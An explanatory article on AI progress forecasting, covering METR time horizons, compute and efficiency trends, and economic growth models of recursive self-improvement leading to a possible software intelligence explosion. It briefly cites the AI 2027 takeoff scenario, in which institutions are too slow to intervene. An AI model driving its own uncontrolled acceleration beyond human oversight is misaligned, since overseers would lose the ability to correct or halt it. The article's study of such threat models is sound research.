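# Central Projections and Recursive Self-Improvement in AI Forecasting: Why a Fast Takeoff Cannot Be Dismissed

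## What central projections and takeoff scenarios are

Forecasts of AI progress usually contain a central projection, the course the forecaster mainly expects, and some allowance for a much faster one. Forecasters mostly build the central projection by extending measured trends, such as the growth of computing power. The faster course depends on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. If that loop is strong enough, years of progress happen within months. People in the field call this a fast takeoff or an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who thinks it possible but unlikely puts it in the tail of the forecast.

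### Median, mode and tail

A forecast of when AI will reach some capability is a probability distribution, even when it is reported as a single year. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI will first be able to do everything an AI researcher does in 2027, 20% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. The other 50% is spread thinly over the decades after that, with a little left for "never". The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is the end of 2030. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is skewed. The event cannot happen much before 2027, but it could easily happen thirty years after.

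Several newspapers have missed this difference. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027*, an AI takeoff story published in April 2025, sets its decisive events in 2027, which was roughly the authors' mode. Their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, ranged from 2028 to 2035. When the team later published a new model, The Guardian, The Independent and others compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a delay. The team's organization, the AI Futures Project, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The articles had used a third kind of summary, the date a model gives when every parameter is set to its median, which can differ considerably from the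 median of the model's simulated runs.

A tail is the part of a distribution far from its center, where each outcome has little probability. Arrival dates have an early tail and a late one. The fast-takeoff tail concerns the speed of progress, which is easily confused with the arrival date. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought, treats the two separately in *Updates from METR report* (2026). After a report by the evaluator METR in the autumn of 2026, he thought it much more likely that AI would soon automate all AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress would accelerate afterwards.

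Whether an outcome is in the tail also depends on whose forecast is used. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave AGI by the end of 2030 about even odds, while Lifland's median was four years later, though the two worked on the same project with the same model. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 (a rough reconstruction from an old forecast) and had moved to 2027 by the end of 2022. Fast takeoff has moved in the same way, and in late 2026 some forecasters put it at the center of their distributions while others still put it in the tail.

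### The inputs to AI progress

Training compute is the computing power used to make a model. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Researchers also need compute for experiments, to test ideas before committing a large training run to them. A third input is the labor of researchers, and the leading companies employ thousands of them. The fourth is data. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support the current pace past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers now rely heavily on models that generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed.

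The last input is software efficiency, or how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a program that set a record at recognizing images in 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year. AI companies produce efficiency themselves, unlike the other inputs, through research labor and experiments. Self-improvement is possible here because AI systems can supply some of that labor.

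Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so a company that triples its software's efficiency on the same chips triples its effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms, and get 11.25, which they round down to 10. Any such product is sensitive to each factor. They also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would make the total after five years 32 times larger. This sensitivity is one reason they think a mean or median forecast may not be very informative for a decision-maker.

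The split between chips and software also matters for the fast case. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. They estimate that AI that made algorithmic progress four times faster would only roughly double the overall pace, because the supply of chips would keep growing at its old rate.

### Three measures of capability

Inputs are easier to count than results. Three measures of results come up constantly in the dispute over whether progress has sped up.

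METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators time human experts on mostly software tasks, fit a curve to the model's success rate at each task length, and find where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone.

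The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for a model's general ability. Epoch AI, the research group that computes it, infers each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several of the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between models and changes in the trend's slope are meaningful. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the index.

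Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A base model is one trained only to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss as a common measure, and published OpenAI's figures as a first step.

The same progress can look different on these scales. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI meant exponential growth in the time horizon. Progress may not show up in loss at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that period came from training after pretraining, including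 the shift to models that reason step by step. A claim that AI progress is accelerating is therefore incomplete without a specified measure.

### Projections and scenarios

A projection is what a trend implies if it continues. A forecaster still has to decide how far to believe it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, documented that step unusually clearly. In January 2026 the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which gave a projection of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent doublings had perhaps been quicker, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of a result below about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of one above about 40.

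The January guess lasted about seven weeks. In February METR measured a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at a time horizon of roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised the guess for December to over 100 hours. The measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had almost run out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. This figure does not really settle which guess was better, though it seems to favor the January median, because METR had by then moved to new and harder tasks.

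A scenario is one story told in detail. *AI 2027* has a fictional company, named models, a theft of model weights and a quarrel over who controls the data centers. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the team chose what seemed most likely on the main points, such as timing and government involvement, and then filled in specifics that each seemed unlikely. Each added detail makes a story less likely to be entirely right. A story with ten independent turns, each 70% likely, has about a 3% chance of getting all ten right, even if it is the most likely story. Readers therefore have little reason to reject a scenario because events have departed from it in some detail, or to accept it because it reads convincingly. A scenario is useful because its author has to specify who does what next and what stops anyone from interfering,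 which a line on a chart does not require.

Scenarios can be slow as well as fast. The best-known ones describe takeoffs, probably because a continued trend makes a thin plot.

### From Good's argument to the software loop

The idea of self-improvement is older than the trends. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

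The argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much. If each generation added half as much as the one before, improvement would never stop, but the total would never exceed twice the first gain. Later writers took up the question of how much each machine would improve. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, discussed the possibility that self-improvement would produce growth at an ever-increasing rate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast Good's idea as a question about reinvestment: how much more thinking ability does a system gain by applying what it already has to improving itself?

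The version now under discussion starts with an AI workforce instead of a single brilliant machine. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, give its fullest recent statement in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. As AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, the effective research staff grows and makes better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, the chips one leading developer has now could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. In Davidson's description of the loop, a higher ECI gives more research labor, which increases total research effort, which raises the ECI further, all with the stock of chips held fixed. If the loop speeds itself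 up without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

The software loop can begin while AI does only part of the work, whereas Good's argument required a machine beyond all human ability. Forecasters should therefore be able to see the loop's early stages in the data. The loop can also fail at any step. For instance, more labor might help little if experiments are the bottleneck, or each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Estimates of the loop's strength therefore range from moderate to extreme. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that Davidson's central estimate in March 2025 was three years of AI progress in one year, with ten years in one also possible.

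### Why software can turn faster than hardware

AI could also speed up AI progress by improving chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a software loop, a chip technology loop (better designs and processes) and a chip production loop (more factories). The loops differ mainly in how long each improvement takes to feed into the next. A company can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as it exists, while making more chips requires manufacturing and construction cycles that take years.

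A made-up example shows how much delay matters. It assumes that each turn of either loop doubles the quality or quantity of what the loop makes. If a software turn takes three months, about the length of a long training run today, software goes through twelve turns in three years and improves 4,096-fold. A chip factory that takes three years to build allows one turn and a twofold gain. This comparison favors software because it assumes the twelfth doubling is as easy as the first, which it may not be. Training runs also limit how short a software turn can be, though developers can shorten it by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

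Forethought argues that even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, the software and chip technology loops together, or all three loops together, might still be enough for an explosion. That explosion would probably begin later, and would have to wait for physical equipment.

Delays outside the laboratory would slow progress more in the central projection than in the fast case. A central projection needs customers to fund hardware spending that grows two and a half times a year. The software loop can run on an AI company's internal use of its own models, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would delay AI's effects on everyone else without slowing the loop much. Laws may also come too late to slow it. Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want measures ready in advance. In *AI 2027*, Congress and the courts are too slow to intervene.

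| | Central projection | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | AI's help to researchers is already in the trend, and growth stays near its measured rate | AI's help raises the growth rate, which brings more help |
| Adoption | Spreads over years, and sales help pay for the next chips | AI companies' own use is enough to drive the loop; the wider economy lags behind |
| Regulation | Legislatures have years to respond, and their rules can bend the trend | Ordinary lawmaking comes too late; rules already in force or a deliberate halt could still bind |

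## How a central projection is built

Forecasters usually build a central projection in five steps. They choose a measure of progress, fit a trend to its past values, check whether the inputs behind the trend can keep growing, extend the line, and put an error band around it. METR's time horizon is a good example to follow because METR publishes its data and code, and several outsiders have reworked them.

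### The measure

On an ideal measure with even units, each extra point would mean the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is like this. The time horizon at least has units that people understand, though they are not quite even. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and compared that with how long the task takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

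The first step is to establish how long each task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks for METR's first measurements, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies.

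METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the longer tasks. They had the same tools as the models, and METR paid bonuses for success and for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. Failed attempts do not count, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks.

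Each model then tries each task about eight times, and the evaluators fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the model's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes, but it reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Its odds of success were four to one at 15 minutes and even at an hour, so each doubling of task length roughly halved those odds. On the same curve, its chance of success is about one in three at two hours and one in nine at eight hours.

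A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third and always failed at another third.

### Why long tasks give noisy estimates

To locate the 50% point, evaluators need many tasks that a model fails and many that it solves. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number to 31, but this was soon too few. Cotra reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model solves nearly every task, the 50% point lies beyond most of the data, and a few results can change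 the estimate substantially.

The human times are also less reliable for long tasks, because fewer people finish them and METR has to guess more often. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

Sparse data was a problem at shorter task lengths too. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in this range. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to.

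These problems affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Kwa and colleagues explain that if the tasks happen to be too easy or too hard for AI, every model's horizon shifts together and the slope stays about the same. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible exception. If METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it was.

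### Whether the tasks are realistic

The more serious dispute is about what kind of work the tasks represent. Unlike most real work, they are self-contained, have clear instructions, and are scored by a program. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the difference by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task involves a new kind of situation or coordination in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success rates by about 8%, but the models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

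Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a common extrapolation of METR's chart with newer evidence from the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation puts the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours at 80% success on September 1, 2026. This is 133 times Naam's central estimate for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the estimate for Google, so in practice the models would be reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

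Much of this gap comes from the comparison Naam chose. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from ECI scores, and METR's own November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success. In 2025, horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If that still holds, METR's figure at 80% would be closer to five hours. At 50% success the gap is smaller still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on real research work, about a tenth of METR's figure.

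METR concedes much of the objection. It describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. On a few of METR's own code problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code, and that the models' success rates fit the contractors' times. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own staff, their familiarity with the work could alone account for most of a tenfold gap.

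METR also replies that the trend holds even where the level does not. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, from different starting points. It has also begun to test judgment directly, and the results favor the critics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's real work, and none met the organization's standard for employees.

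The forecast depends on whether the gap between test tasks and real work is constant. A constant tenfold gap delays the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or about 12 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and 23 months if they double every 7, but doesn't change the slope. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, the slope is also wrong, and the extrapolation fails for real work. Naam's evidence for this is mainly OpenAI's data from June to October. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but more data of the same kind could settle whether the gap is widening.

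### The trend and its inputs

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. For the 13 models, released from 2019 to early 2025, the line gave a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months. To estimate the uncertainty, they redrew their sample of tasks and attempts at random 10,000 times and refitted the line each time. In 95% of cases the doubling time was between 171 and 249 days.

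A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends, but both fitted the data to March 2025 much worse. Many people expect progress to follow an S-curve, but METR did not use one because it had seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data could move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. The choice of period matters more than the choice of curve, since a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, about half that of the fit to the full period.

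The next step is to look at the inputs, because a trend in results can continue only if something keeps driving it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Another year of fourfold growth would take that rate to about $160 billion, and a second year to about $640 billion. A projection for 2027 needs one more year of such growth, but a projection for 2030 needs three or four, and it is hard to see who would pay for the last of them.

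The supply of chips is a constraint, as well as money. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Their compute can therefore grow faster than the total supply for a while if they take a larger share, but this would be a one-time gain of at most three- to fivefold. They also need compute to serve their customers, whose demand seemed in May 2026 to be growing much faster than the capacity to meet it.

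### A worked extrapolation

The calculation starts from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A common target for extrapolation is a working month of 167 hours, which is 6.2 times as long, or 2.6 doublings away. Reaching it would take a little over nine months at 3.6 months per doubling, or a little over eighteen months at the older doubling time of seven months.

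The starting point affects the projection about as much as the rate does. The table repeats the calculation with the starting level 2.3 times higher or lower, which is the error ErnestScribbler considered. It also shows the result for 80% success instead of 50%, using the fivefold ratio from 2025.

| Horizon in November 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | If doubling takes 3.6 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
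|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (as reported) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 62 hours (2.3 times higher) | 1.4 | April 2027 | September 2027 |
| 12 hours (2.3 times lower) | 3.8 | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 5.4 hours (80% success) | 5.0 | May 2028 | October 2029 |

These dates differ by two and a half years, and no row allows for growth speeding up or slowing down. Forecasters cannot derive that part of the error band from statistics, so they add it by judgment, as Cotra did in January 2026.

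Cotra also doubts that a month-long horizon would mean much. A team can divide up most month-long software projects, unlike an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them, some managing and some doing the work, might make progress on projects of almost any size. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

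### Projections to 2030

Owen's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) presents one of the most thorough central projections, from a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI. The projection assumes that companies keep scaling up compute until 2030, which would take hundreds of billions of dollars and gigawatts of electricity. The full version, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, examines compute, investment, data, hardware and energy before extrapolating benchmark results in software, mathematics, biology and weather prediction. Owen thinks the possible obstacles can be overcome. He projects that by 2030 AI will write scientific software from plain-language descriptions and answer complex questions about biology protocols, though its effects on society may lag well behind. This kind of method includes AI's help with research only to the extent that past trends already reflect it.

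The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) instead gives four scenarios, from stalled progress to accelerated progress, and treats all four as plausible. Assumptions about compute and AI's help with research can therefore vary across the scenarios. Progress could stall because compute stops growing, for instance, or accelerate because AI takes over more of the research. The scenarios are useful for testing a policy, but they give no median, so a reader who wants one has to decide how likely each scenario is. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a similar report from the British government's GO-Science, states that its scenarios are not predictions.

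A third projection, from early 2026, assumes that growth will slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Developers were rapidly moving compute into reinforcement learning, but that shift would end once it made up a sizable part of their spending. The post therefore expects growth to fall back in 2026 or 2027. Even so, it holds that the current rate suggests AGI within a median of three years.

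### How earlier forecasts fared

Enough time has passed to check the 2025 trend. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in February 2025, the long-run doubling time of 212 days would have taken the best models to about 8 hours by November 2026, and the 104-day fit to the then-latest models would have taken them to about 67 hours. The reported figure was 27 hours, so the 212-day trend was too low by a factor of about 3.5 and the 104-day trend too high by about 2.5. METR changed its tasks in between, so the exact factors do not mean much. Kwa and colleagues expected a month-long horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, which now looks late. The forecast slowdown has not happened so far, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, but it could happen by the end of 2027.

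Panels of forecasters did worse on mathematics. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Their central forecast was about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, forecasters with outstanding records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025.

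Extrapolating from benchmarks did not prevent the same kind of mistake. Owen projected that in 2030 AI would be helping mathematicians formalize proofs, which means rewriting them so that a computer can check them. AI had gone well beyond that by late 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Owen was extrapolating from scores on problems with known answers, and those scores give little idea of when AI will solve open problems.

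### What a straight line assumes

Most of these forecasts were too slow, which may have been because AI was already speeding up its own development or because companies spent more than anyone expected. The trend line can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. AI has been helping its developers write code for several years, and any speed this added is part of the measured slope. Extending the line keeps that contribution at its past size, so it does not allow for better models helping more than today's do.

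A trend line can even stay straight while two opposite changes cancel out. For example, growth in compute might be slowing while AI's help with research is increasing.

Over short periods the assumption makes little difference. Suppose that AI's growing help makes each doubling of the horizon take 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. A month-long horizon would then arrive after 8.7 months instead of 9.5, and the measurements are too noisy to distinguish the two. But ten doublings would take 23 months instead of 36. An accurate forecast for next year is therefore only weak evidence that feedback is not getting stronger.

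## How self-improvement makes growth hyperbolic

If the time horizon doubles in 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first ten doublings take 23 months, the first twenty just under 32, and the first fifty just under 36. The doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years. At a constant pace, the time horizon would grow only about a thousandfold in that time.

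This is hyperbolic growth. Its percentage rate, which would stay constant in exponential growth, rises with the quantity itself, so steeply that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. A rising rate alone does not guarantee this. If successive doublings took 3.6 months, then half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, growth would keep speeding up, but the total time would increase without limit, so the quantity would stay finite at every date.

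The series doesn't explain why doublings should get shorter. Researchers mostly explain this with a model economists developed to describe how research makes a whole economy more productive.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995. In the form that Chan and colleagues use, it is a single equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. If A is 1 in 2024, and a model built in 2025 needs a third as much computing power to match a 2024 model, A has risen to 3. E is research effort, the amount of skilled work that goes into improving the software.

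The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff raises the speed by only about 50%, because people duplicate work and wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. With a fixed staff and a β of 1, every doubling of quality halves the growth rate, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

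AI companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring. When research effort grows at a steady rate, software quality eventually grows steadily too, at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 2, software quality doubles twice each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Full automation changes the model because E then depends on A. If software improves so that each AI researcher needs half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, and the growth rate becomes:

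growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Software can also improve by making each AI more capable instead of cheaper to run. For that case, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

The sign of λ − β now decides what happens, which is the same as asking whether r is above or below 1:

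- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, for example, it takes 15% longer. AI goes on improving AI, but more and more slowly.
- If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers just make up for the harder problems, and growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is hyperbolic. The 10% shortening in the opening example corresponds to λ − β = 0.15.

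The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. For example, r is 1.25 both when λ is 1 and β is 0.8 and when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, but the doubling time shrinks by 13% per step in the first case and 7% in the second. Growth could also jump at the start, because automation could multiply the research staff almost overnight. Neither r nor λ − β measures this jump, so a loop with r below 1 could still begin very fast and then slow down.

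### The date at which the formula diverges

The equation has an exact solution. With A set to 1 at the start, m standing for λ − β and g for the starting growth rate:

A(t) = 1 / (1 − m × g × t)^(1/m)

The bracket reaches zero, and A reaches infinity, at t = 1 / (m × g). In the opening example, m is 0.152 and g is about 2.2 per year, so t is about three years.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a more general test. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by the current speed. If all these times, added up from the start to infinity, come to a finite total, the formula diverges at that date. The total is finite whenever the speed is proportional to a power of A above 1. It is infinite if the speed is proportional to A × log A, even though growth is still faster than exponential. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. That version passes 1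 at the same point as λ/β, but the two are otherwise not comparable.)

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to reach infinity. Physicists treat an infinity in a model as a sign of where the model must fail, and we can read the date at which this equation reaches infinity the same way: by then, some factor missing from the equation must be limiting growth. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

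Ord's main contribution is to show how much depends on the generation time, his term for the time it takes to go once around the loop. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in a real loop it happens in separate turns. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. This happens only because the length of each turn shrinks toward zero. If every turn takes at least three months, there are at most four a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite at every date, however large the gains per turn.

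Ord considers it highly unlikely that the turns can get arbitrarily short. In the scenario he finds plausible, the growth rate rises while AI takes over the work and the turns shorten. Once the turns reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, and it levels off as software nears its limits. A hyperbola may fit the accelerating part well, but rising growth rates alone do not show that growth is hyperbolic. If an index of AI capability grew 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would never reach infinity in finite time.

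The choice of measure can also produce an infinity. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite when the machine never fails. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, however long the task. Such a model could still be poor at things the tests do not cover, such as learning from experience.

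### Tenfold acceleration in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues set λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the model, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after 8.5 doublings. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software alone has been raising training efficiency. Rounding up to nine doublings, they calculate that the tenfold increase would take 17 months from full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

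The figures below follow from the solution above, but Chan and colleagues do not give them. A first doubling of 4.5 months implies a starting growth rate of about 1.6 a year (or 1.5 if calculated from the rounded year and a half). The table, derived in the same way, compares the accelerating path with one that grows at the starting rate throughout.

| Months after full automation | Pace, relative to the start | Software quality if growth accelerates | Software quality at the starting rate |
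|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 13 | 5 |
| 17 | 10 | about 360 | about 10 |
| 18 | 19 | about 1,900 | 11 |
| 19 | infinite | infinite | 13 |

The two paths are hard to tell apart for the first six months, and most of the difference appears in the last few months. By month 17, software quality doubles every two weeks, but training a leading AI model can now take three months or more. The growth model is therefore already doubtful by the time it reaches tenfold acceleration, and the last two rows are not credible.

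The estimate of a year and a half is sensitive to the inputs. A first doubling in 4.5 months means that software improves about sixfold a year. If it improves threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and tenfold acceleration takes about 29 months. The λ of 1.40 is a bigger problem because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio r is sound even if its two parts are not, but the speed of acceleration depends on the parts. With the same r, tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 37 months if λ is 0.6.

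The calculation starts from today's pace, as if adding millions of AI researchers brought no immediate speed-up, and this simplification makes the estimate too long rather than too short. A year and a half is a reasonable illustration of what an r near 1.4 could do, but one year or three would be about as easy to defend.

### Estimates of r from past research

If research effort and software quality have both grown steadily, one can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by that of research effort, but both are hard to measure.

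Efficiency is easier to measure, because old software still runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) describes a test on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. In many areas of computing, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years, though some areas have stagnated.

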